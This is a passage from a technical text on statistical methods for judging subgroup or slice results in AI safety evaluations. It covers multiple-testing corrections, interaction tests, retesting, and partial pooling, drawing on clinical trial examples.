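With 15 tests at the 5% level, as in the ENOS stroke trial, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. The count of tests must include every analysis that could have produced a false alarm, including those left out of the report. Multiple outcomes, time points, cut-off points and statistical methods also add to the count, as Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, a manual for judging subgroup claims in medicine. In an AI evaluation, the extra analyses may come from trying several graders, system prompts or scoring thresholds.

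The manual describes a trial of surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery. The investigators tested more than 20 patient characteristics and found surgery seemed to help less in patients on low-dose aspirin. A later trial randomly assigned surgical patients to low or high doses, and its results suggested that low doses were better. Readers can discount such a subgroup finding only if they know how many characteristics the investigators tested. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the reporting standard for randomised trials, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) therefore ask investigators to separate planned subgroup analyses from later ones and to discuss the number of analyses where it matters.

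Suppose an evaluator sends 100 prompts in each of five harm categories. In the table, the p-value is the probability of getting at least as many harmful responses as observed if the true harmless rate is exactly 95%. The last three columns show the threshold that each p-value must not exceed under three common corrections for the number of tests.

| Harmful responses in 100 | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
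|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 11 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 8 | 0.128 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.742 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

With m tests at level α, the corrections work as follows:

- Bonferroni compares every p-value with α/m. Here it flags one category.
- Holm compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It flags two categories.
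- Benjamini–Hochberg compares the i-th smallest p-value with iα/m, finds the last one within its threshold, and flags that category and all those with smaller p-values. It flags three.

Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Holm flags everything Bonferroni flags and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices. It suits an evaluator who screens 200 slices to decide which to examine further and can tolerate a few wasted checks. If a single alarm would block a release, Holm is the better choice. No correction is necessary when every slice must be shown to meet the floor, because, by Berger's argument, that requirement already limits false acceptance.

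The number of pairwise comparisons also grows quickly with the number of models. Four models form six pairs. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Uncorrected tests found at least one difference in 19% of simulations, and Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. The uncorrected figure would be 26% if the tests were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in three pairs. The paper also compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards.

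Comparing every pair of slices creates the same problem, since ten slices form 45 pairs. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a software toolbox for testing medical imaging models, reduces the number of comparisons by comparing each slice only with its complement, and then applies Holm's correction. For women under 25, it defines the complement as patients who are neither female nor under 25, so the comparison leaves out men under 25 and women 25 or older.

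### Slices found by search

An evaluator cannot correct for the number of slices if that number is unknown, as it often is when someone notices a pattern in the results. In *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews*, reviewers who support the US Preventive Services Task Force regard any significance test as unreliable for a subgroup difference found this way.

Slice discovery algorithms automate the search by grouping similar examples that a model gets wrong. A person then describes what the examples in each group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether these descriptions are accurate for a model that recognises objects in photographs. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on. Some groups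 came from two discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors.

The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of the same object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

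| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. A description that fitted most of the 20 photographs was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. Of the two algorithms' descriptions that fitted at least 15 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all their descriptions. The three students who saw each group all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups.

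Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms themselves cause many of the wrong descriptions, because they are designed to collect errors. If a model misses 10 of 100 photographs of giraffes behind trees, an algorithm may return only those 10. The group looks coherent and has a high error rate, even though the model recognises most photographs of this kind. Someone evaluating a language model who finds a slice this way should write down a description of the slice, collect new prompts that fit it, and treat the results on those prompts as the first real test of the slice.

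### Testing whether the slices differ

A slice that falls below the floor does not necessarily differ from the others, and testing each slice separately and comparing the verdicts does not show whether it does. *Introduction to Trial-Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) gives an invented trial in which a blood-pressure drug reduces deaths by 27% in patients aged 50 or over and by 29% in younger ones. The result is significant only in the older group, because it has almost twice as many patients. A test for a difference in effect between the groups gives p = 0.89.

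That test is an interaction test. For two slices with estimates θ̂₁ and θ̂₂, it divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (θ̂₁ − θ̂₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

In the invented evaluation, 92.0% of responses were harmless in the stalking family and 97.6% in the other three families combined. The null hypothesis is that both have the same true rate, so the standard errors can use the overall rate of 97.0%. This gives z = 5.56/1.80 = 3.1, beyond the ±1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, and a p-value of 0.002. The z formula is rough when failures are few, and Fisher's exact test gives 0.007. Stalking was singled out because it had the lowest score of the four families, so a Bonferroni correction multiplies that p-value by four, to about 0.03. The true rate of harmless responses is probably lower for stalking than for the other families, although a direct test of the stalking rate against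 the floor is inconclusive (p = 0.13).

Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, simulated trials in which a treatment had the same effect in every subgroup to measure how misleading separate tests can be. The interaction test wrongly found a difference between subgroups in 5% of simulations, as expected. Comparing significance subgroup by subgroup wrongly found one in 7% to 66%, depending on whether the treatment had an overall effect. Usually, the effect was significant in only one subgroup. This is a likely result when a trial with 80% power is split into two equal halves, because each half has about 51% power and exactly one will be significant in about half of such trials (2 × 0.51 × 0.49).

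For more than two slices, Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances from the average, each divided by its squared standard error:

Q = Σ (θ̂ₖ − θ̄)² / SEₖ²,

where θ̄ is the average weighted by 1/SEₖ². If all K slices have the same true rate, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, so its average value is K − 1. In the invented evaluation, with standard errors based on the overall rate, fraud contributes 1.4, weapons 1.0, hate speech 0.7 and stalking 8.6. The total is 11.7 on 3 degrees of freedom, and p = 0.009. Standard errors based on each family's own rate would lower Q to 6.2 and raise the p-value to 0.10, mainly because they treat the stalking score as noisier. An evaluator should therefore choose the formula before seeing the results, or use an exact test.

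Two further quantities describe how much the slices differ:

- I² = (Q − (K − 1)) / Q, or zero if this is negative. It estimates the share of the variation between the observed scores that comes from true differences. Here it is 74%.
- τ² is the variance of the true rates across slices. A common estimate is (Q − (K − 1)) / (Σvₖ − Σvₖ²/Σvₖ), where vₖ = 1/SEₖ². Here τ² is 3.6 squared points, so the true rates have a standard deviation τ of about 1.9 points.

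τ is usually more useful to an evaluator than I², because I² rises with the number of prompts. With ten times as many prompts and the same observed rates, I² would rise to 97%, while τ would rise only from 1.9 to 2.2 points. With four slices, both estimates are very uncertain.

Q can also help identify what the slices have in common. Godolphin and colleagues use ten invented trials of the blood-pressure drug, which have a Q of 18.23. Q is 3.34 among the four low-dose trials and 1.29 among the six high-dose trials. The remaining 13.60 comes from the difference between the two groups, which with one degree of freedom gives p = 0.0002. An evaluator with 70 slices, one for each combination of ten harm categories and seven languages, could use the same method to measure how much of the variation lies between languages. Godolphin and colleagues warn that low-dose and high-dose trials may differ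 in other ways. Slices in different languages may likewise contain prompts of different difficulty.

### Effects in opposite directions

Slices can differ a lot without the worst one being bad. In *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, White and Elbourne (2005) distinguish quantitative interactions, where a treatment helps every group but helps some more than others, from qualitative interactions, where it helps one group and is useless or harmful in another. The breast-cancer drug tamoxifen shows a quantitative interaction because it works in tumours with and without oestrogen receptors, but better in those with them.

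The Gail–Simon test looks for effects in opposite directions. As *Sex differences in cancer mechanisms* sets it out for men and women, the null hypothesis is that a treatment helps both or harms both. The test computes two sums,

Q⁺ = Σ θ̂ₖ²/SEₖ² over the slices with positive effects,

Q⁻ = Σ θ̂ₖ²/SEₖ² over the slices with negative effects,

and rejects the null hypothesis if the smaller sum is large enough. At the 5% level, the smaller sum must exceed 2.71 with two slices and 5.43 with four. Both directions therefore need strong evidence. In the trial of the lung-cancer drug gefitinib, on the logarithmic scale, the smaller sum is about 25, so the drug almost certainly did better than chemotherapy in patients with the EGFR mutation and worse in those without it.

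To apply the test to a floor, the evaluator can define each slice's effect as its distance from the floor. In the invented evaluation, three families are above the 95% floor and together give a Q⁺ of 33. Only stalking is below it, with a Q⁻ of (3/2.7)², or 1.2. The data show that the families differ, but the p-value of about 0.40 means they do not show that some families meet the floor while another misses it. Tanniou and colleagues note that the usual tests for qualitative interaction have little power, so this result does not show that the stalking family meets the floor either.

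### What a non-significant test leaves open

Interaction tests, which check whether an effect differs between groups, need far more data than tests of an average effect. If the average effect in a trial has standard error s, the effect in each half of the patients has standard error 1.41s, and the difference between the halves has standard error 2s. To detect a difference as large as the average effect with the same power, the trial needs four times as many patients. A difference a fifth as large needs 100 times as many, which agrees with simulations by Brookes and colleagues. They warn against trusting an apparent lack of difference in a trial that wasn't designed to detect one.

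If two families have true rates of 97% and 92%, a comparison with 100 prompts in each has only about a 34% chance of finding a significant difference. Reaching 80% power takes about 320 prompts per family. To show that two slices are alike, the evaluator must set the largest acceptable difference in advance, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. With 100 prompts each and scores of 97% and 96%, the interval runs from about −4 to +6 points, which is far too wide to show that the slices are alike.

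Interaction tests have low power, so some statisticians accept a higher significance level for them. Godolphin and colleagues mention 10%, provided the researchers agree on it in advance. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* calls a difference "plausible" when the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.15 and "surely" meaningful when it is below 0.05. "Surely" is too strong, because a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence for a difference that was improbable to begin with.

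The result also depends on the scale. Suppose a new model halves the harmful-response rate in two families, from 4% to 2% for fraud and from 16% to 8% for stalking. The families do not differ on the ratio scale, but the improvement in percentage points is four times as large for stalking. Ratios also depend on whether we count harmful or harmless responses, because the harmless rate rises by 2% of its old value for fraud and by almost 10% for stalking. If a treatment has any effect and the groups start from different rates, the effect cannot be equal on every scale. Tanniou and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the scale in advance. A floor is a minimum rate, so distances from it should be in percentage points.

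The choice of performance measure can have the same effect. Sutariya and Petersen tested a chest X-ray model and found that, among patients with an abnormality, the share it wrongly cleared differed significantly between racial groups. Its ability to rank patients, measured across all decision thresholds, did not differ significantly. With one threshold for everyone, similar ranking ability led to different error rates, and the errors are what affect patients.

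### How credible is the difference?

A small p-value does not make an implausible difference likely. ICEMAN users combine the p-value with other evidence by answering five questions about a subgroup claim from a single trial.

| Question | Answer that supports the claim most | Answer that weakens it most |
|---|---|---|
| Did the investigators predict the direction of the difference? | Yes, in a protocol written beforehand | No, or they predicted the opposite |
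| Does earlier evidence support it? | A closely related trial found the same | Earlier evidence points the other way |
| Is chance an unlikely explanation? | Interaction p-value of 0.005 or less | Interaction p-value above 0.05 |
| Did they test few characteristics, or correct for the number? | Three or fewer, according to a protocol, or a correction | More than about ten, without a correction |
| If the characteristic is continuous, did they avoid arbitrary cut-off points? | They analysed the full range | They picked the cut-off that gave the largest difference |

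The answers lead to an overall credibility rating of very low, low, moderate or high. These ratings correspond roughly to a probability below 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or above 75% that the difference is real. Two answers of the most damaging kind usually cap the rating at low, whatever the other answers are. For ratings of low or very low, the manual recommends using the overall estimate for every subgroup.

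The manual applies the questions to CRASH-2, a trial that gave injured patients tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding. The drug cut deaths from bleeding by 32% when patients received it within an hour of injury and by 21% when they received it between one and three hours. Among patients treated after three hours, deaths from bleeding were 44% higher than on placebo. The interaction p-value was below 0.0001, and the investigators said they had predicted the direction. The manual still gave the finding only a moderate rating, partly because no earlier trial supported it.

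In *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020), Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues concede that the instrument's thresholds are arbitrary and that the experts who set them disagreed. They also doubt that anyone will ever have enough data to check the ratings, because investigators rarely try to replicate subgroup findings. The instrument is a useful list of questions, but its probabilities are guesses. It also covers only claims that a difference exists, so a low rating does not show that a suspicious slice is safe. With a language model, the average is often a poor substitute for the slice's own result.

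Burke, Sussman and colleagues (2015), in *Three simple rules to ensure reasonably credible subgroup analyses*, express the role of plausibility as a calculation. They treat a subgroup analysis like a medical test and apply Bayes's rule:

odds that the difference is real = (power / significance level) × prior odds

A prior probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. At 20% power and a 5% significance level, a significant result multiplies those odds by four, to 0.21, which is a probability of 17%. The table gives the probability that a significant finding is real or, for ten comparisons, that all the significant findings are real.

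| Prior probability | 20% power, one comparison | 20% power, ten comparisons | 80% power, one comparison | 80% power, ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 11% | 46% | 12% |
| 20% | 50% | 36% | 80% | 38% |
| 50% | 80% | 69% | 94% | 71% |

Burke and colleagues consider 5% a generous prior probability that the effect in an average published subgroup analysis is real. Of about 1,200 such analyses in leading journals, 7% were significant, hardly more than the 5% expected by chance. They would let a subgroup result influence treatment only if the prior probability was at least 20%, and would rarely test more than one or two subgroups per trial. As a counterexample, they cite an exploratory analysis of one trial, which suggested that patients with diabetes did better with bypass surgery than with a procedure that opens the arteries from inside. Doctors had little reason to expect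 this, but later evidence has mostly supported it.

The prior is probably higher for AI evaluations, because safety training can be uneven across harm categories. At a prior of 50% and a power of 34%, as in the comparison of two families with 100 prompts each, a significant difference would have an 87% chance of being real. But nobody has measured how often harm categories truly differ, so the evaluator has to justify the prior from what is known about the model's training.

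### Star signs and American patients

The star-sign result from the ISIS-2 trial shows how far a p-value and credibility can diverge. An interaction test can compare the ratio of aspirin deaths to placebo deaths under Libra and Gemini with the same ratio under the other ten signs. If aspirin and placebo patients were equally numerous under each sign, the logarithms of the two ratios differ by

ln(150/147) − ln(654/869) = 0.020 + 0.284 = 0.304,

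with a standard error of √(1/150 + 1/147 + 1/654 + 1/869) = 0.127. This gives z = 2.4 and an interaction p-value of about 0.02. The trial's own estimate for the two signs was a 9% increase in deaths, according to SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart*, which suggests that the numbers were not quite equal and would make the p-value smaller still.

The p-value of 0.017 is low because the investigators chose the two signs after seeing the results. Twelve signs form 66 pairs, and multiplying the p-value by 66 gives more than 1, so the finding is not significant after a Bonferroni correction. A star-sign effect was also improbable before the trial. Even if one such effect in 10,000 were real and the trial had 80% power to detect it, a significant result would raise the probability that the effect is real to only 0.16%.

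Statisticians still disagree about MERIT-HF, a trial of the beta-blocker metoprolol in 3,991 patients with heart failure. Metoprolol reduced deaths by about a third overall, but the hazard ratio for death was 1.05 among the 1,071 American patients (95% interval 0.71 to 1.56) and 0.55 among everyone else (0.43 to 0.70). The FDA compared the two groups after seeing the results and found an interaction p-value of 0.003.

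Wedel, DeMets and colleagues (2001), in *Challenges of subgroup analyses in multinational clinical trials*, attributed the difference to chance. They tested for differences between all 14 countries and found p = 0.22. When the outcome included both hospital stays and deaths, American patients on metoprolol did as well as the others. Among Americans, the hazard ratio was 2.24 in those with milder heart failure and 0.80 in those with more severe disease, a pattern they considered hard to explain biologically. Nothing they knew about the patients or their treatment accounted for the difference.

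A test across 14 countries has 13 degrees of freedom, so ordinary variation among the other countries can mask one unusual country. If the American difference were real and the other countries varied only by chance, the 14-country test would typically give a p-value of about 0.08. The regulator's test is more sensitive to a difference in one particular country, but it doesn't adjust for how that country was chosen. Multiplying its p-value of 0.003 by 14 to correct for that choice gives 0.04, which is borderline. The Gail–Simon test gives a p-value of about 0.40, so the evidence that metoprolol harms Americans is much weaker than the evidence that it helps them less than other patients.

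Later evidence did not settle the matter. *Influence of global region on outcomes in heart failure Beta-blocker trials* (O'Connor, Fiuzat and colleagues, 2011) combined MERIT-HF with trials of other beta-blockers. Deaths fell by 8% among American patients, which was not significant, and by 36% elsewhere. Because the analysis includes the MERIT-HF patients and the trials tested different drugs, it does not independently confirm the MERIT-HF result. O'Connor and colleagues leave open whether the cause is chance or a difference in patients or medical care. The American label for metoprolol states that "it is not known whether these represent true differences or chance effects", as Tanniou and colleagues report. Few heart failure physicians would withhold the drugs, according to a commentator quoted in NEJM.

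### Retesting on fresh prompts

To settle the MERIT-HF question, researchers would have had to give thousands of American heart-failure patients a placebo instead of a drug that probably prolongs life. Bath and colleagues propose strict conditions for following up a promising subgroup in a new trial, including a plausible mechanism, a significant interaction test and support from other outcomes. An evaluator can retest every failing slice, whether or not it meets such conditions, because new prompts are usually easy to produce.

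In the example with ten categories of 100 prompts and a floor of 95%, a model with a true rate of 97% in every category fails at least one category in about 57% of evaluations. Suppose the evaluator retests each failing category on 100 fresh prompts and rejects the model only if a category fails both times. A category with a true rate of 97% fails once with a probability of 8.1% and twice with a probability of 0.7%, so the chance of rejecting this model falls to about 6%. A category with a true rate of 90% still fails both times in 89% of evaluations.

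A larger second sample is better still. The table shows the chance that a category fails both rounds.

| True rate in the category | Fails the first 100 prompts | Also fails 100 new prompts | Also fails 400 new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 94% | 56% | 31% | 43% |
| 92% | 82% | 67% | 81% |
| 90% | 94% | 89% | 94% |

With 400 new prompts, the chance of rejecting the good model falls below 1%, and the retest almost never clears a category at 90%. Retesting the good model takes about 320 extra prompts on average, because most of its categories pass the first time. This approach uses far fewer prompts than sending 400 in each of the ten categories from the start, which takes 4,000 and still rejects the good model 10% of the time.

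Retesting only the failures favours the developer, because a category that passes the first round by luck is not retested. A category at 94% therefore goes undetected more than half the time under either version. An evaluator who needs to catch small shortfalls should use more prompts in the first round or also retest categories that pass narrowly.

The evaluator must set the rule before the first round, including the number of retests, the size of the new sample and the score it must reach. If a developer may keep retesting until a category passes, a category with a true score of 90% will pass within ten attempts about 45% of the time. The second decision should use only the new prompts. A category with a true score of 97% that fails the first round has 6.6 harmful responses in that round on average instead of 3, and including the old prompts would carry over this bad luck.

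A retest rules out chance but not a mistake that affects both rounds. If the grader wrongly marks refusals as harmful when they repeat the user's request, the slice will fail again for the same reason. The evaluator should therefore read the failing responses before the retest and, if the grader is wrong, correct it for every slice, not only the one that failed.

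## Criteria that combine pooled evidence with slice-level floors

A retest needs new data, which can be expensive. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tokens for a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in some benchmarks. An evaluator who cannot afford more data can still learn more from the existing results by using some slices to help estimate others. The evaluator can also combine a strict test of the average with a looser requirement for each slice.

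### Partial pooling

Partial pooling uses a model with two levels:

- The observed rate θ̂ₖ in slice k varies around the slice's true rate θₖ, with standard error σₖ.
- The true rates vary around a common average μ, with standard deviation τ.

If both kinds of variation follow normal distributions, the best estimate of the true rate in slice k is

Bₖθ̂ₖ + (1 − Bₖ)μ, where Bₖ = τ²/(τ² + σₖ²).

Bₖ is the weight on the slice's own result. If τ² is zero, every weight is zero and every slice gets the same estimate, which is full pooling. As τ² grows, the weights approach 1 and each estimate approaches the slice's own result. Between these extremes, the estimates move towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Estimates for small slices move furthest because their standard errors are largest.

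Cancer researchers use such models in basket trials. *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* (Zhou and Ji, 2024) illustrates them with a trial of imatinib in ten subtypes of sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue. Of the 179 patients, 28 (15.6%) responded. The table applies the formula to five of the subtypes, taking 15.6% as the average and assuming τ is 5 points.

| Subtype | Responses | Observed rate | Weight on own result | Partially pooled rate |
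|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liposarcoma | 7 of 29 | 24.1% | 0.35 | 18.7% |
| Leiomyosarcoma | 6 of 28 | 21.4% | 0.35 | 17.6% |
| Peripheral-nerve sheath tumour | 1 of 5 | 20.0% | 0.09 | 16.0% |
| Ewing sarcoma | 0 of 13 | 0.0% | 0.20 | 12.6% |
| Rhabdomyosarcoma | 0 of 2 | 0.0% | 0.04 | 15.1% |

The investigators compared imatinib's response rates in ten subtypes with a reference rate of 30%. When liposarcoma is analysed alone, there is roughly a 19% chance that its true response rate is above 30%. Partial pooling reduces this to well under 1%, because imatinib also did poorly in the other subtypes. The investigators concluded that imatinib was not active in any of the ten.

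The result depends on τ, which cannot be estimated precisely from ten small groups. Cochran's Q for these data is 6.6, below the 9 expected from chance alone, so the usual formula estimates τ² as zero and pools the subtypes completely. But the subtypes may still respond differently. Zhou and Ji therefore give τ a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and average over the values that remain plausible afterwards.

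### The probability that every slice meets its floor

Software for these models draws thousands of sets of true rates that are plausible given the data and the prior. The probability that every slice reaches its floor is the share of sets in which they all do. A significance test does not provide this probability.

The next table shows it for the invented evaluation with four families, where 92.0% of stalking responses were harmless and the floor is 95%. Each row uses a different assumed value of τ, with the average taken as known.

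| τ, in points | Estimate for stalking | Probability that stalking meets 95% | Probability that all four families do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pooling) | 97.0% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 95.5% | 71% | 68% |
| 1.9 (estimated from the data) | 93.9% | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 9% | 7% |
| Very large (separate slices) | 92.0% | 4% | 3% |

The same 1,000 responses can therefore support very different conclusions, depending on how similar the evaluator assumes the families to be. For stalking to have a 95% probability of meeting the floor, τ would have to be below about 0.7 points. An evaluator who knows that the developer trained the model much less on stalking than on fraud would have little reason to believe τ is that small.

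Basket trials usually apply a probability threshold such as 0.95 to each cancer separately. A claim about every slice requires the joint probability, which can be much lower than the probability for any single slice.

### Partial pooling in AI evaluations

Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute released HiBayES, software for fitting these models to AI evaluations. They recommend judging a threshold by the probability that it has been crossed, because a point estimate gives no guidance in close cases. If the warning level is 25% correct answers on a test of dangerous capabilities, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% should cause almost equal concern.

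In Luettgau and colleagues' first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). These estimates were close to the raw scores because pooling has little effect on slices this large. The overall score changed more, from about 78% when every question counts equally to midway between the two domains under HiBayES. These two figures use different weights and so support different claims, although Luettgau and colleagues say that the simple average overestimates performance.

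A second example compared the same model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks with 257 to 3,498 questions each. HiBayES and ordinary t-tests both found that GPT-4o did better on the same two benchmarks. The third example used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Four models made about ten attempts per task at various levels of reasoning effort, producing 11,650 observations. Each model usually solved a given task every time or never, so a statistical model that allowed for this extra variation between tasks fitted better. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but it did not clearly help o1 on the hardest tasks.

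Two choices in *HiBayES* could mislead an evaluator with small slices. In the first example, the prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), whereas Zhou and Ji use 0.3 for what they call strong borrowing. Thousands of questions can override such a tight prior, but 20 prompts cannot, so a small slice's estimate would move a long way towards the average. *HiBayES* also treats two results as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. A slice with very few prompts has a wide interval that can easily contain another slice's interval, so this rule makes small slices more likely to count as equivalent.

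*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods on question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark. The simpler methods are ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples single items, and a cluster bootstrap that resamples groups of related items. The first two ignore the grouping and gave biased estimates. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is useful but does not prove accuracy, because a strong prior keeps estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

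Keller and colleagues tested a related method, generalized linear mixed models, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed models estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. For generalized accuracy, they produced narrower confidence intervals than averaging question scores, but they required more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

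The statistical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives the example of two tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. On one, about simple tables of data, results varied more between questions but were more consistent when a model answered the same question again. On the other, about logical fallacies, the reverse was true. To estimate performance more precisely, an evaluator mainly needs new questions for the first kind of task, while repeated answers to the same questions help more for the second.

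Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested partial pooling by hiding most of the data. They ran four small language models on datasets with about 40 to more than 200 subgroups, drew a small sample from each dataset 1,000 times, and compared the estimates with the results on the full data. Their method is empirical Bayes, which estimates the spread between subgroups directly from the data. It shrinks each result towards a prediction based on features such as the subgroup's topic and the model's confidence, instead of towards one overall average:

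estimate = [A/(A + σ²)] × observed result + [σ²/(A + σ²)] × prediction

A is the estimated variance of the true results around the predictions, so it corresponds to τ². On multiple-choice questions, the average squared error was 30% lower than with separate estimates and 20% lower than with the predictions alone. Confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than for separate estimates, though some contained the true value less often than the intended 95%. The method did worse than separate estimates on text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a dataset with mostly large subgroups, with a squared error of 0.0016 compared with 0.0010.

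These error figures average over all subgroups. A method can improve the average by making most estimates slightly better, even if it makes the estimate for one unusual subgroup much worse, and a worst-slice criterion depends on that subgroup.

### When shrinkage hides a bad slice

Partial pooling moves a low-scoring slice's estimate towards the average, whether the low score comes from bad luck or a real failure. Zhou and Ji measured this effect by simulating trials of a drug in four cancers, with 20 patients per cancer. They counted the drug as promising in a cancer if its response rate there was 35%, and not promising if it was 20%. They set the thresholds so that a drug with a 20% rate in all four cancers had a 5% chance of passing in at least one.

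| Borrowing between cancers | Promising in all four: passes in all four | Promising in three: passes in the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Moderate | 18.9% | 8.7% |
| Strong | 63.6% | 33.9% |

Strong borrowing makes it far easier for a good drug to pass in every cancer, but in a third of trials it also accepts the drug for the one cancer in which it doesn't work. The figure of 0.2% is low partly because the thresholds correct for four tests. By Berger's argument, a claim about all four cancers needs no correction, but testing each at the 5% level would raise the figure only to about 2.5%. Zhou and Ji also tried thresholds strict enough to limit the error rate to about 5% in all six situations they studied. A drug that was promising in every cancer then passed in all of them in 9.3% of trials with moderate borrowing and 12.8% with strong borrowing. Most of the apparent gain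 therefore came from allowing more errors.

One reply to this objection is to allow for slices that are unlike the others. The exchangeability–nonexchangeability model (EXNEX) gives each slice a prior probability, often 50%, of belonging with the others. If the slice belongs, its estimate borrows from their data. Otherwise, its estimate comes from its own data. The final estimate averages the two cases, weighted by how well each fits the data.

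*A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) tested EXNEX and a modification of it. The modified version excludes a slice from borrowing if its result is too far from every other slice's, and the remaining slices borrow more if their results are similar. The table shows each method's result for the colorectal patients in the vemurafenib trial, none of whom responded. The last column comes from simulations of five cancers with 13 patients each, where the drug worked against four of the cancers.

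| Method | Estimated colorectal response rate | Probability that it exceeds 15% | Simulations that accept the one bad cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | 0.9% | 0.8% | About 10% |
| Ordinary partial pooling | 9.7% | 25.9% | 42.1% |
| EXNEX | 5.9% | 11.3% | 16.1% |
| Modified EXNEX | 6.1% | 9% | 11.2% |

Ordinary partial pooling would not have approved the drug for colorectal cancer, since 25.9% is far below any reasonable threshold, but it made a clear failure look uncertain. EXNEX removed most of this distortion, though its rate of wrongly accepting the drug for the cancer in which it did not work was still above the 10% that Daniells and colleagues were aiming for.

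The protection reduces statistical power. When the drug worked in all five cancers, separate analysis detected the effect in an average of 88.0% of tests per cancer, compared with 89.8% for the modified model and 92.2% for EXNEX. The modified model is safest when it borrows very little information between cancers. In these simulations, it borrowed information for a cancer only if another cancer had exactly the same observed response rate.

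EXNEX also works less well for small slices. With group sizes from the real trial, where the bad cancer had only seven patients, it accepted that cancer in 27.6% of simulations. Seven patients are too few to show that a group differs from the others. Small slices benefit most from borrowing, but real failures are also hardest to detect in them.

An evaluator can instead report how similar a slice must be to the rest of the data to support a conclusion. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* (Best, Price and colleagues, 2021) did this for mepolizumab, an asthma drug tested in 551 adults and 25 adolescents. Asthma attacks were 33% less frequent among adolescents on the drug, but the interval ran from an 83% reduction to a 168% increase. The paper combined two priors, one based on the adult results and one that assumed almost nothing, and varied the weight between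 them. The benefit for adolescents became convincing once the adult prior had a weight of about 0.7. If attacks among adolescents had been 25% more frequent on the drug, the required weight would have been 0.95. Readers can decide whether that much confidence in the relevance of the adult results is reasonable.

### A pooled test with a condition on each slice

A two-part rule tests the average strictly and each slice more loosely, without a model of how the slices are related. Drug trials run in several countries offer a precedent. Besides the rule about direction, MHLW's *Basic principles on Global Clinical Trials* (2007), the Japanese health ministry's guidance on such trials, describes one that asks whether a region keeps a set share π of the overall effect, provided that the overall effect is significant:

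θ̂_region > π × θ̂_all

The share π is often a half. If the true effect is the same everywhere, the region meets this condition with a probability of

Φ[(1 − π)z / √(1/f − 2π + π²)],

where f is the region's share of the patients and z is the true effect divided by the standard error of the overall estimate. This formula does not condition on a significant overall result, which makes little difference in a trial with high power. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RegionSizeR*, an app that estimates both versions by simulation, use the example of a trial with 554 patients, a true difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.5. With π at a half, the formula gives a region with 10% of these patients a 78% chance of meeting the condition, and a region with 30% of them a 93% chance.

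That trial has over 99% power. The next table shows a trial with 90% power, again with π = 0.5. The last column assumes that the drug has the planned effect elsewhere but no effect in the region.

| Region's share of patients | Meets the condition if the effect is the same everywhere | Meets it if the drug has no effect there |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 32% |
| 20% | 78% | 26% |
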